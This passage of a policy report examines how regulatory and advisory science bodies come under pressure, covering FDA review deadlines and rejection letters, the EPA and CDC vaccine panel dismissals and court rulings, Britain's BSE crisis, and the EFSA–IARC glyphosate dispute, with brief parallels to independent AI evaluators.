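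A separate team, Downing and colleagues, found a similar pattern in a 2017 *JAMA* study of 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third were later withdrawn or received a new boxed warning or an official safety alert. These events were 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved close to a deadline. But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest.

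Speed alone doesn't seem to be the danger. Both results could arise because difficult drugs take longer to review, and neither study could observe whether reviewers dropped questions for lack of time. Two teams have found more problems with drugs approved just before a deadline, so deadlines plausibly have some effect, but its size is unknown.

The 30-day limit in Executive Order 14409 could put AI evaluators under the same pressure if a troubling result came in the fourth week. A fixed test period would be safer if evaluators could pause it while a developer answered questions, and could report that they did not have enough time to reach a verdict.

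The FDA now has fewer people to meet its deadlines. After a mass departure of staff in 2025, it still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026).

### Publishing the refusals

The FDA publishes its reviews of the drugs it approves, but for most of its history it kept rejection letters confidential and let companies decide what to tell the public. In 2015, FDA researchers led by Peter Lurie compared 61 rejection letters with the companies' press releases. The press releases mentioned 93 of the letters' 687 reasons for refusal, about 14%. This is the best available measure of how much is left out when a company reports an examiner's findings about its own product, as Anthropic did with CAISI's verdict on the safeguards of Fable 5.

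In 2025, under Commissioner Marty Makary, the FDA began to publish the letters, starting with old ones and then adding new ones soon after sending them. It paused publication in April 2026 after a law firm petitioned it on behalf of an unnamed drug manufacturer. It confirmed the pause in July and resumed publication days later, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. The petitioner wanted companies to get notice before publication so that they could contest what the FDA left unredacted. This request is fair if companies have only a short time to object, since the letters can contain trade secrets.

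Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued in June that the FDA broke its own regulations by publishing letters about unapproved drugs, according to RAPS's *Expert*. Scott Gottlieb, an earlier FDA commissioner, had favoured publication but dropped the idea because redacting confidential information would take too many staff. The agency now has 1,000 vacancies, so staffing remains an obstacle.

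By then Makary had resigned. *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that in November the agency appeared to have stopped publishing the letters again, and that it had quietly shelved Makary's programme of extra-fast reviews. The contents of some letters still reach the public. In early December, *Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026) drew lessons from the rejections that Summit Therapeutics and Capricor Therapeutics had received in November. But companies waiting for a verdict and patients hoping for a drug cannot count on seeing the letters. Publication depended on one commissioner's enthusiasm, much as CAISI could issue public reports only as long as nobody told it to stop.

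### The committees in 2026

The open-meeting rule has lasted better because Congress wrote it into law. The FDA still holds public votes, including one in July 2026 on treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma. In September it announced a nationwide search for new committee members and called the committees "a cornerstone" of its process (FDA, 2026), but it didn't say in the announcement how often it would consult them.

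The quality of a public vote depends on who sits on the panel. In July an FDA panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides, short chains of amino acids that wellness clinics promote, although there was little substantive evidence that they worked or were safe. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, called the vote a victory for the agenda of Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The week before, FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. The 1972 Act let anyone watch the meeting, but its requirement that panels be balanced was much less useful to outsiders.

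The people who choose the advisers keep changing too. Kyle Diamantas was acting commissioner when the FDA announced its search in September, and by December 1 Sara Brenner was. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reports that some analysts expect no permanent commissioner for the rest of President Trump's term. The people appointed to the vacant seats will influence the committees' votes for years, and the Act leaves their selection almost entirely to officials, as the government's vaccine advisers had already found out.

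## Replacing the experts: air pollution and vaccine panels in the United States

An official who dislikes a panel's advice can overrule it in public, as the FDA did with Aduhelm, or replace its members. Four heads of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have changed its science panels since 2017, three under President Trump and one under President Biden. In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed every member of the committee whose votes help decide which vaccines insurers must pay for.

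### Two science panels at the EPA

Congress created the EPA's Science Advisory Board in 1978. Its several dozen members review the science behind the agency's work in general. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, which has only seven members, advises on what limits the evidence supports for six common pollutants, including ozone and fine particles (soot). The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set these limits and review them every five years. The Act reserves one committee seat each for a member of the National Academy of Sciences, a physician and someone from a state air agency, but the EPA's administrator chooses who fills them.

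The administrator may reject the committee's advice but must explain any important difference in writing, and companies or campaigners can then challenge the explanation in court. An administrator who wants a weaker limit therefore takes much less legal risk if the committee recommends it too.

### The ban on grant-holders

On October 31, 2017, Scott Pruitt, Trump's first EPA administrator, barred anyone holding an EPA grant from sitting on the agency's advisory committees. He said the aim was independence, since scientists who rely on the agency for money might hesitate to criticise it. He said that members of three committees had received $77 million in grants over three years.

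The EPA has to defend its rules, so it is fair to worry about advisers who take its money. But the agency awarded research grants by competition, and a scientist did not have to agree with it about soot to keep one. Federal ethics rules already kept advisers out of decisions about their own grants. The directive made university researchers choose between their grants and their advisory seats, but it exempted state, tribal and local governments that held grants. Pruitt issued no matching ban on advisers who took money from companies the EPA regulates, so a consultant to an oil company could serve without giving up the client.

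Robyn Wilson, a risk researcher at Ohio State University, kept her grant, lost her seat on the Science Advisory Board and joined one of the lawsuits against the directive. Pruitt chose Tony Cox, a consultant who had done work for the American Petroleum Institute, to chair the clean-air committee. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office reported that, for 20 appointments to the two panels, EPA staff had not written down which candidates they recommended and why, as the agency's own procedure required.

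Courts ruled against the EPA three times in 2020. In February a federal judge in New York struck down the ban because the agency had not explained why it had dropped its earlier view that grant recipients could serve. The appeals court in Boston then revived a dismissed lawsuit, holding that judges can review whether a panel meets the Federal Advisory Committee Act's requirements on balance and undue influence. In April the appeals court in Washington found much the same fault with the ban as the New York judge had.

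The EPA did not appeal the New York ruling, but by then the ban had shaped appointments for 27 months, and the scientists it had excluded did not automatically return. The courts in New York and Washington objected more to the EPA's failure to explain the ban than to the ban itself, so a future administrator who justifies it carefully might be able to bring it back.

### A panel that met without the agency

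The committee's seven members cannot cover everything from air monitoring to heart disease, so the EPA had long appointed a larger group of specialists to help with each pollutant. In October 2018 Andrew Wheeler, then the acting administrator, disbanded the group on particles partway through a review and left the work to the committee. The committee asked for the specialists back the following spring, but Wheeler gave it a pool of consultants instead.

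A year after their dismissal, 20 of the specialists met near Washington anyway. Chris Frey, an environmental engineer at North Carolina State University, chaired the meeting. The group followed the official procedure as closely as it could, including taking public comments. It concluded that the annual limit on fine particles, 12 micrograms per cubic metre, did not protect public health and should fall to between 8 and 10. Most of the official committee advised keeping the limit, and Wheeler did so in December 2020.

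The unofficial group was not neutral. Its host, the Union of Concerned Scientists, was an advocacy group that was suing the EPA over the grant ban, and its members were contradicting the man who had dismissed them. But anyone could read their reasons and compare them with the official committee's. The group had no legal standing, so Wheeler did not have to explain himself to it if he rejected its advice, as he did with the official committee.

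In March 2021 Michael Regan, Biden's EPA administrator, dismissed all the members of both panels and invited them to reapply. The new clean-air committee's chair, Lianne Sheppard, had belonged to the disbanded group. Most of its members recommended a limit between 8 and 10, and in 2024 the EPA chose 9. Frey had by then taken a senior science post at the agency.

Regan had a legitimate grievance, because he had inherited panels shaped by a ban that courts had found unlawful. But he could have restored the excluded scientists gradually, as terms ended, and by dismissing both panels instead he set a precedent. On January 28, 2025, eight days after Trump returned to office, the EPA's acting head dismissed both panels again, and the agency blamed the previous administration for politicising them.

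New studies of fine particles appeared between 2019 and 2022, but the committee probably changed its conclusion more because its members had changed than because of those studies. Each side can now say that the other chose its panel to get the answer it wanted, which makes it hard for anyone outside the field to trust either answer.

### Vaccine votes with legal consequences

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines since 1964. Small working groups study the evidence, the full committee votes in public, and the CDC's director adopts, changes or rejects its recommendations.

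*Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, by the federal judge Brian Murphy (2026), describes how Congress has tied insurance coverage and public spending to these votes. Private insurers must cover a vaccine at no charge once the committee has recommended it and the director has adopted the recommendation. Medicaid, the public insurer for people on low incomes, must cover it too, and the schedule determines some veterans' benefits. The committee also draws up the list of vaccines that the government buys, through the Vaccines for Children programme, for children whose families might not be able to afford them.

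The schedule also affects lawsuits. People injured by a listed vaccine claim compensation from a federal fund, which largely protects doctors and manufacturers from being sued. In August 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors, published its own schedule. The same day, Kennedy warned on social media that doctors who departed from the CDC's list would lose that protection.

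### Seventeen dismissals

Kennedy, a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members on June 9, 2025. He wrote in the Wall Street Journal that conflicts of interest had plagued the committee and that it had become a "rubber stamp" for vaccines. His department also justified the dismissals by saying that the administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority of the members until 2028.

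The evidence on conflicts of interest does not support dismissing every member. In the medical journal JAMA that August, Genevieve Kanter, who had also studied the FDA's committees, and her colleagues reported that about 43% of members had declared a conflict in 2000 but only 5% in 2024, or roughly one member in a committee of 17. Most of the recent conflicts were research funding rather than personal income.

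Kennedy had also cited a 2009 inspector general's report that found omissions in 97% of CDC advisers' disclosure forms. An omission is not necessarily a conflict, but the same report found that the CDC had failed to identify or resolve potential conflicts for almost two-thirds of the advisers. Self-reported figures can miss a lot, as the later payments to FDA advisers showed. If Kennedy suspected this in 2025, he could have had auditors check the 17 members' finances and then dismissed anyone who had hidden something. He published no finding that any of them had.

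He named eight new members two days later. Two of them, Robert Malone and Martin Kulldorff, had served as expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck. A rule against financial interests in vaccines would have had to cover that work too.

Selection had previously taken about two years and involved an open call for candidates, letters of recommendation, conflict-of-interest forms and a review by a steering committee. Murphy calculated that Kennedy's process must have taken less than four months, since Kennedy had only become secretary in February. Kennedy also removed professional societies, which his department called "special interest groups", from the working groups. Their members had helped to review the evidence there, so the committee lost much of its peer review as well as its own members.

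### What the new committee did

In June 2025 the new members voted against flu vaccines that contain thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. In September they stopped recommending the COVID vaccine for routine use, leaving the decision to each patient and doctor, and recommended against the combined shot for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, according to Spencer Fane's *Judge Pauses Overhaul of Vaccine Committee and Recommendations*. In December they voted 8 to 3 to let parents decide on the hepatitis B vaccine for newborns whose mothers test negative for the virus. Until then, nearly all newborns were supposed to get the vaccine.

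The CDC's director could have refused to adopt these recommendations. Susan Monarez, whom the Senate had confirmed in July, lost the job in August after less than a month. She told a Senate committee that Kennedy had demanded that she promise in advance to approve the panel's recommendations. Kennedy denied this. His deputy, Jim O'Neill, became acting director, and the CDC adopted the recommendations.

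Even this committee was too slow for the administration. On December 5, 2025, Trump ordered a quick comparison with other countries' vaccine schedules. A month later O'Neill cut the number of vaccines that the CDC recommends for all children from 17 to 11. He acted on the advice of three health officials from outside the CDC and did not consult the committee. Kennedy had also bypassed the committee in May 2025, before the dismissals, when he ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children.

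### The court's answer

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued in July 2025 over the COVID order, and they added the later changes to the suit as they happened. On March 16, 2026, Murphy suspended the January schedule, the appointments of 13 members and every vote they had taken. He has not made a final decision, but he found that the groups would probably win on these points.

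The January schedule was the easier question. Congress had named the committee in several laws, and Murphy reasoned that those references would mean nothing if the director could ignore the committee. The government's lawyer argued that the schedule was entirely up to officials and, when asked, said that a court could not review a CDC policy that encouraged people to catch measles.

The appointments were harder to assess because the law requires balance but doesn't define it. Murphy compared each member with the committee's charter, which calls for knowledge of vaccines or immunisation. He found that at most six of the 15 members at the time had meaningful experience, including the two newest, whom he assumed to be qualified. Six others, including a psychiatrist and a transplant surgeon, had no relevant experience that he could see. An MIT professor of operations management had published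 two papers on vaccines, both within a few months of his appointment.

A judge is not the ideal person to assess this, and Murphy admitted that fuller evidence might change his conclusion. But the government had given him little more than the short biographies on the committee's website. He also relied heavily on the fact that Kennedy had ignored the committee's written plan for balanced membership without explaining why. The EPA's grant ban failed for a similar reason.

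In the same ruling, Murphy refused to block Kennedy's original COVID order, because the CDC's later changes had probably overtaken it or the order was never a final decision. He called it a close question whether the doctors' groups faced the kind of lasting harm that justifies an emergency order. He also did not reinstate the 17 former members.

### A committee that cannot meet

The government appealed, but only over the 13 appointments. *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026) leaves the suspension of both the new schedule and the committee's votes in place for now. This makes sense if control of the committee matters more than any single recommendation, because the same members could take the same votes again.

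Woodward and Zorn argue that courts cannot review an appointment to an advisory panel because it changes nobody's rights until the director adopts a recommendation. Yet they also argue that a quick decision is needed because, without a working committee, no new vaccine for flu, COVID or RSV (a common respiratory virus) can join the schedule and qualify for coverage. The doctors' groups have a similar problem, because they told the court that the committee was "primarily advisory", which helps to keep it under the open-meeting law, but also complained about the legal effects of its votes.

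The two sides also disagree about what the EPA rulings mean. Murphy relied on the Boston court's 2020 decision. Woodward and Zorn reply that Pruitt had issued a written rule barring a whole class of scientists, whereas Kennedy only made a series of appointments. If the court accepts this distinction, officials would have a good reason to write down as little as possible, because a policy of exclusion could be defeated in court only if it was written down.

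Their complaint about the remedy is stronger. The government had asked Murphy to suspend only as many members as needed to balance the committee. He declined because choosing who could stay would have meant designing the committee himself. Instead, he suspended all 13 members whose appointments the groups had challenged, which left two, too few to vote. At the appeal hearing on October 6, Chief Judge David Barron said it was hard to know "precisely what harm this relief was designed to address" (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*).

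No ruling on the appeal has been reported since. By the hearing, the committee had cancelled two meetings, and Raymond reported that it would probably cancel another in late October. The government says Kennedy has not named replacements because the court might block them too. He could reduce that risk by advertising the seats and appointing people with obvious vaccine expertise, as earlier secretaries did.

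Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026) reported in August that Kennedy was recruiting members for another panel, the National Vaccine Advisory Committee, which had last met in 2024. This panel's advice does not trigger insurance coverage, so it cannot replace the suspended committee, but it could give an official's preferred policy some expert backing.

### Rival schedules

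Doctors and states acted without waiting for the courts. The American Academy of Pediatrics kept recommending COVID vaccines for very young children after the CDC stopped doing so. In September 2025 California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint vaccine advice, and several northeastern states set up a similar group. Some states rewrote laws that had tied pharmacists' powers or insurance coverage to the federal committee. Arizona and other states have since filed a brief in the appeal, as has an alliance of governors, according to Georgetown Law's *American Academy of Pediatrics et al. v. Kennedy et al*.

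These bodies were better placed than the EPA's unofficial particle group, because states can change their own laws and doctors can follow their own professional society. The insurers' trade association also helped by promising that its members would keep covering, until the end of 2026, every vaccine on the federal schedule as of September 1, 2025. But that promise was temporary, no state or medical society can order federal purchases for poor children, and families had to decide which schedule to believe.

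Kennedy had said he wanted to restore public trust. In polls by the health research group KFF, the share of adults who trusted the CDC for vaccine information fell from 63% in September 2023 to 50% in September 2025. Most of the drop was among Democrats, while trust among Republicans was about as low as two years earlier. About two-thirds of adults trusted the pediatricians' academy. The decline began before the dismissals, so the dismissals cannot explain all of it, but these figures show no sign that the new panel won over people who had distrusted the old one.

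### Why the seats are worth fighting over

Pruitt and Kennedy both justified their changes by citing conflicts of interest, and some conflicts are serious. A conflict rule can protect a panel's impartiality, or it can remove the people most likely to disagree with the official who writes it. One way to tell is to check whether the rule treats similar interests on the other side the same way. Pruitt's rule covered money from the agency but not from industry. Kennedy dismissed people with no declared conflict and appointed two people who had worked on lawsuits against a manufacturer. The White House's reported objection to Collin Burns as director of CAISI is open to the same suspicion.

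Officials are more tempted to replace a panel's members when its advice has legal force. Kennedy ignored the vaccine committee in May 2025, and he could have kept ignoring it if it only wrote reports. But its recommendations bind insurers once the CDC director adopts them, so whoever controls the seats can change which vaccines millions of people can get free of charge. The clean-air committee has less power, but an administrator's decision is easier to defend in court when it matches the committee's advice.

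### Four ways to protect a panel

Fixed terms did little to protect either panel. Vaccine advisers served overlapping terms of up to four years. With 17 seats and evenly spaced terms, about four seats open each year, so a new secretary would need a little over two years to appoint a nine-member majority. The department's complaint that it would have to wait until 2028 shows that the terms would have worked as intended. Kennedy got around them because nothing restricted his power to end a term early.

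A law allowing removal only for good cause, such as misconduct or a hidden conflict, would have closed that gap. It would probably also have stopped the EPA's mass dismissals of 2021 and 2025. Pruitt could still have removed members by calling an EPA grant good cause, so the law would also have to define a conflict and keep the appointing official from redefining it. But such a law would have left Regan working for years with panels shaped by an unlawful ban.

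The Supreme Court may also make it harder to protect advisers from dismissal. In June 2025, in *Kennedy v. Braidwood*, it upheld the way the secretary appoints members of a different panel, whose recommendations on cancer screening and other preventive care also bind insurers. It did so partly because the secretary can remove the members at will and block their recommendations. The law called the members independent, but the Court did not read this as a limit on removing them. Congress would therefore find it easier to protect advisers from dismissal if their advice were not binding. An AI evaluator that can block a release might have to accept weaker protection than one that only publishes its findings.

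Officials gain less from dismissing advisers when an outside body nominates the replacements. If Kennedy had needed to choose new members from a list drawn up by a body such as the National Academies, he could still have dismissed the old ones but would have gained much less by it. The clean-air committee's reserved seats don't achieve this, because the administrator can look for a sympathetic physician or academy member to fill them. The nominating body would itself come under pressure, and it would need members from outside the professions that benefit from the advice. Members of the pediatricians' academy, for example, know a great deal about vaccines but also earn money from giving them.

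Court review produced results in both cases, but late. The EPA's ban lasted 27 months. Kennedy's appointees served for nine months and took part in several major votes, which Murphy suspended. Courts also depend on written standards, which officials can sometimes remove. When Kennedy began making appointments, federal rules required advisory committees to have a plan for balanced membership. The government dropped that requirement in December 2025, during the lawsuit. Murphy could still use the vaccine committee's existing plan, but a new panel might not have one.

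The other difficulty is that a court can suspend a bad panel more easily than it can replace it with a good one. Congress could address this by letting dismissed members serve until their replacements have gone through the required selection process. Under that rule, the vaccine committee would have kept meeting during the lawsuit, and Kennedy would have had a reason to choose successors a judge would accept.

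## European food safety from mad cow disease to glyphosate

Ministers can misuse a panel without replacing its members. During Britain's mad cow epidemic, the government kept its scientific advisers, followed most of their advice and quoted them constantly, but tended to leave out their doubts.

### How "remote" became "safe"

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. It spread through feed made partly from the remains of other cattle. Nobody knew whether people could catch it by eating beef. The best clue was scrapie, a similar disease that sheep had carried for over two centuries without any sign of harming people.

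In April 1988 the government appointed a working party of four scientists under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist. The following February they concluded that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, and the agriculture minister, John MacGregor, relayed this to Parliament (Hansard, 1989). The scientists had also warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong. Their estimate rested largely on the comparison with scrapie, and nobody had yet tested it by experiment. Over the next seven years ministers repeated the estimate far more often than the warning.

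The working party suggested keeping certain offals out of baby food. In June 1989, according to Hansard, the government answered that manufacturers were not using them anyway, but that it would regulate to give "even more reassurance to the public". That November it banned cattle brains, spinal cords and some other organs from all human food. The ban was probably its most useful step to protect consumers. But slaughterhouse workers had been hearing for months that the danger was remote, and in 1995 inspectors were still finding pieces of spinal cord on carcasses.

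Southwood later testified that, before the work began, Sir Derek Andrews, the agriculture ministry's top official, told him he hoped it would not lead to more public spending. Andrews disputed this, according to Farmers Weekly's *BSE Inquiry* (1998). If Andrews did say it, the working party knew from the start that advice to spend more would be unwelcome.

Southwood was also more worried about injections of cattle serum than the public knew. The serum was then used in a range of vaccines and other medicines, and in a private letter of July 1989 he saw a "moderately high" risk from injecting it, according to Farmers Weekly's *Government adviser saw BSE risk to humans in 1989* (1998). The letter concerned injections, so it doesn't contradict what he had written about beef.

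In 1990 the government set up a standing panel, the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC). That May, after a pet cat died of a similar disease, MacGregor's successor, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of television cameras.

On March 20, 1996, Britain's health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told the Commons about ten people with a previously unknown form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder. He said there was still no scientific proof that beef could transmit BSE (mad cow disease) to people, but that SEAC, the government's advisory committee on the disease, thought the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the 1989 offal ban (Hansard 1996). The new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease eventually killed 178 people in Britain.

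Dorrell's wording was careful, but few people still trusted ministers on beef. Hansard records that the agriculture minister, Douglas Hogg, announced measures the same day that SEAC had recommended, including deboning the carcasses of cattle over 30 months old. Within two weeks the government had to ban all meat from those cattle because shops and shoppers would not accept a weaker measure. Five days after the announcement, according to Hansard, Dorrell told MPs that science was "not a substitute for political or personal choice", which ministers should have said in 1989.

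### What the Phillips Inquiry found

A public inquiry led by Lord Phillips, a senior judge, reported in October 2000 that the government had not lied about BSE. Ministers and officials sincerely believed that the risk to people was remote, so they worried more about public panic than about being wrong. Phillips called their campaign of reassurance a mistake, and found that people felt betrayed when the government announced in 1996 that BSE had probably spread to humans.

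The inquiry also criticised secrecy. For about six months after they identified BSE, government vets restricted what outside scientists could learn about it, partly out of concern for exports. Later, ministers asked SEAC which policy to adopt and then presented its answer as the scientists' decision, though the committee had no special knowledge of what a measure would cost or what shoppers would tolerate. Phillips wanted committees to publish their advice and explain their uncertainty, and departments to keep enough expertise to question that advice.

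In *'Too secret...too late'*, Southwood blamed the farming ministry for taking a "soft" line with industry and for reading scientific advice too optimistically. That advice was largely his, so he had a reputation to defend. But the ministry did have a conflict of interest, because it was supposed to both promote British farming and protect people from its products.

### An agency that decides in public

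The Food Standards Agency, which opened in April 2000, is a government department without a minister. It answers to Parliament through health ministers, so the farming ministry has no control over it. Its board debates and decides policy at open meetings, and the law allows it to publish its advice to ministers. Just Food reported that on the day the Phillips report came out, the agency's first chair, Sir John Krebs, promised that nobody would again withhold vital information about food risks from the public.

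The agency soon had to show it would keep that promise. Scientists feared that sheep might have caught BSE from the same feed, and that scrapie, a sheep disease with similar symptoms, was hiding it. No one had found a case on any farm, and a ministry in 1989 would probably have kept quiet. The agency told the public about the theoretical risk and said what it didn't know. It did not advise anyone to stop eating lamb, and sales did not collapse.

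The agency handled the end of the ban on older cattle in a similar way. Its board concluded at an open meeting in 2003 that testing the animals could replace the ban, and ministers made the change in 2005 without a public scare. The epidemic had shrunk greatly by then, so the agency had an easier job than its predecessors. Still, both cases count against the old assumption that people panic if officials admit uncertainty.

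The agency's independence did not stop a new government from moving nutrition and much of labelling policy in England back to ministries in 2010.

The European Union set up the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in 2002, after mad cow disease (BSE) and a scandal over dioxin in Belgian chickens. EFSA assesses risks, and the European Commission and national governments decide what to do about them. The EU later used much the same division of work for its scientific panel on AI.

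The EU budget funds EFSA, so a company can't reward it for a favourable opinion. But companies seeking approval carry out or commission most of the safety studies, and pay for them. Silano and Silano count this among the reasons some citizens distrusted EFSA, and the glyphosate dispute made that distrust a political problem.

### Two verdicts on a weedkiller

Glyphosate is the world's most widely used weedkiller. Monsanto introduced it in the 1970s as Roundup, and the German company Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classed glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Eight months later EFSA judged it unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. Experts from every participating EU country except Sweden agreed with EFSA.

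A common explanation is that the two bodies answered different questions. IARC assesses hazard, which is whether something can cause cancer at all, not how likely it is to do so at the doses people encounter. It puts red meat and night-shift work in the same category as glyphosate. A regulator also has to assess risk, which depends on exposure. *EU hazard classification of glyphosate* (Ryan and Rasenberg, 2023) describes this as two steps, in which the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) judges the hazard and EFSA then adds exposure.

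That explains only part of the disagreement, because EFSA and ECHA also disagreed with IARC about the hazard itself. The agencies used different evidence. IARC considers only public studies and data, while EFSA also had unpublished company studies. EFSA's verdict covered only glyphosate, while IARC also looked at products such as Roundup, in which some of the added ingredients are more toxic than glyphosate.

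The two sides also interpreted the same animal studies differently. Suppose an experimenter divides 200 mice into four equal groups, gives one group no glyphosate and the others rising doses, and finds a rare tumour in three mice, all in the highest-dose group. If the experimenter compares only that group with the untreated one, chance alone would put all three tumours there about 12% of the time, and scientists usually dismiss results that chance would produce that often. A trend test uses all four groups, and chance would put all three tumours in the highest-dose group only about 1.5% of the time. IARC gave weight to such trends. The German authorities, who drafted the EU's assessment, had at first relied on the companies' own statistics.

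Regulators reasonably replied that some of the mice had received enormous doses, and that a hundred comparisons at the usual 5% threshold can be expected to produce up to about five false alarms. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Glyphosate ECHA classification* (2022) quotes the toxicologist Peter Clausing, who objected that ECHA had to dismiss tumour findings in five mouse and seven rat studies to reach its conclusion. Clausing belonged to a coalition that wanted glyphosate banned, but the number of studies is a fair reason to ask for an explanation. ECHA (2022) told its critics that its committee had considered the full scientific report and every comment from a public consultation.

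Studies of people haven't settled whether glyphosate causes cancer. Andreotti and colleagues (2018) followed more than 54,000 American pesticide users and found no overall link. A year later, Luoping Zhang and colleagues pooled that study with others and estimated a 41% higher risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, among the most heavily exposed. About 2% of Americans get this cancer in their lifetimes, so a 41% increase would raise the risk to about 2.8%. That would matter a good deal to a farm worker, but the estimate is little evidence about the risk from traces of glyphosate in bread.

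### Copied pages and hidden studies

Outsiders could not check EFSA's verdict against the company studies, because companies treated the studies as confidential. EFSA refused several requests for them. In March 2019 the EU's General Court ruled that EFSA had been wrong to refuse, because the public's interest in information about emissions into the environment outweighed the companies' commercial interests.

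Two months earlier, Stefan Weber and Helmut Burtscher-Schaden had compared the German draft with the companies' application, at the request of members of the European Parliament. They found that the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) had copied about half of its chapters on published health studies, including a passage on how the companies had chosen and judged those studies. BfR replied that assessors normally keep an applicant's text when they agree with it.

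BfR presented the companies' description of their method as its own, so readers could not tell whether BfR had done the checking itself. Copying may be efficient, and a copied sentence can be true, but BfR could have avoided most of the damage by marking what it had copied.

Companies could also choose which studies to submit. If a harmful chemical produces a warning in half of all properly run studies, a company that runs three and hides any that produce a warning has an 87.5% chance of having at least one clean study to submit. Axel Mie and Christina Rudén (2023) checked 35 studies on how pesticides affect the developing brain and found that companies had given all 35 to American regulators but withheld nine from European regulators.

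### The campaign against IARC

Others acted on IARC's finding, although IARC itself cannot ban anything. California listed glyphosate as a cause of cancer, and thousands of Americans with lymphoma sued Monsanto. In 2020 Bayer agreed to pay up to $10.9 billion, mostly to settle such claims.

An internal Monsanto plan from February 2015, which came out in the lawsuits, included the aim to "orchestrate outcry with IARC decision". Monsanto wrote the plan before IARC's experts had met, so it can't have been a response to their reasoning. Republicans in Congress later questioned whether the United States should keep funding the agency.

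Some of the criticism was still fair. Christopher Portier, an American statistician, had advised the IARC panel but had no vote on it. Within days of the verdict, he signed a contract with lawyers preparing claims against Monsanto, and he later urged European officials to reject EFSA's finding. The contract came too late to affect IARC's discussions directly, but the prospect of such work can influence an expert, just as the prospect of payment after a vote can influence an FDA adviser.

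Reuters reported in 2017 that the panel's chair, Aaron Blair, had known of unpublished results from the large study of American pesticide users that showed no link to cancer. Blair testified that the results would have affected the analysis. IARC's rule against using unpublished results keeps out evidence that outsiders cannot check, but here it also excluded some of the best evidence available.

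Reuters also obtained a draft of IARC's chapter on animal studies and found ten places where the final version dropped or changed a statement that glyphosate had not caused tumours. IARC said that experts revise drafts as they argue. It had earlier asked its panel not to hand over their working papers, so that they could speak freely, but the leaked draft appeared without the arguments behind the changes, and hostile readers supplied their own explanation. The UN's climate panel publishes its drafts with reviewers' comments, and IARC could have done the same once it had finished.

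### The 2019 regulation

More than a million Europeans signed a petition in 2017 to ban glyphosate and to base approvals on studies commissioned by public authorities rather than companies. The Commission refused the ban but proposed rules to increase openness, which became *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) and took effect on March 27, 2021.

Companies and laboratories must now notify EFSA of a safety study before they start it. If a company leaves a notified study out of its application, or submits one it never notified, it must give a good reason or EFSA will not accept the application. EFSA publishes the submitted studies when its assessment begins, which makes them easier to check, though companies can ask to keep details such as manufacturing processes secret. Only the notification rule addresses studies a company would rather hide. EFSA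 can also commission its own studies in serious controversies, Agence Europe reported.

EFSA asks the public what other evidence exists, and the Commission planned to spend four years inspecting laboratories, according to Food Safety News (2021). Governments also gained influence. From July 2022, each of the 27 member states had a seat on EFSA's management board, according to an EFSA presentation. That could give them more reason to defend EFSA, or more chances to pressure it.

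Little public evidence yet shows whether the regulation has improved EFSA's verdicts. EFSA's *Update on the implementation of the Transparency Regulation* lists the new procedures but not their effects, and many older studies fall outside the duty to notify. The law also came too late for a full test on glyphosate, because the companies had applied for renewal in December 2019. They did, however, put their studies online voluntarily. Ní Chearnaigh (2021) questioned whether publication should be compulsory. Companies reasonably worry that competitors will use studies they paid for, but the regulation leaves their intellectual property rights in place.

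### The Italian rats

In June 2025 the Ramazzini Institute, an independent cancer research centre in Bologna, published a study of rats exposed to glyphosate from before birth until the age of two. The institute reported leukaemia and other cancers, even at doses that EU authorities consider safe. PAN Europe, a campaign group, complained that the authorities had ignored early warnings from this research when they renewed glyphosate's approval in 2023, though the results were then preliminary and unpublished.

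BfR replied that the study's design made it hard to compare with earlier ones, and asked for the raw data. BfR had its own work to defend, but anyone would need the data to check the result. EFSA and ECHA questioned the institute's researchers in December 2025. EFSA (2026) published the minutes and written answers the following March, with parts blacked out at the institute's request. Researchers often hold back data they still hope to publish, but campaigners had spent years demanding that companies release their studies in full, and now an independent institute was asking for secrecy. The 2019 notification rules apply to companies seeking approval, not to outside scientists.

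After a public consultation, ECHA's committee decided on September 8, 2026, that the study did not change its view that glyphosate should not be classified as causing cancer. Henderson reported in *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data* that the committee would publish its explanation "within a few months". Releasing the explanation with the verdict would have been better, particularly because the committee was reviewing its own earlier opinion.

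The American dispute has become more political. In June the Supreme Court ruled for Bayer. Maurin (2026) pointed out in *Pestizid unter Krebsverdacht* that the case was about which authorities have jurisdiction, not about cancer. In September Gillam (2026) reported in *EPA and HHS Teaming Up on Expanded Review of Glyphosate Weedkiller Safety* that the EPA and Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s health department were widening their review. Kennedy was on the legal team that won the first Roundup trial in 2018.

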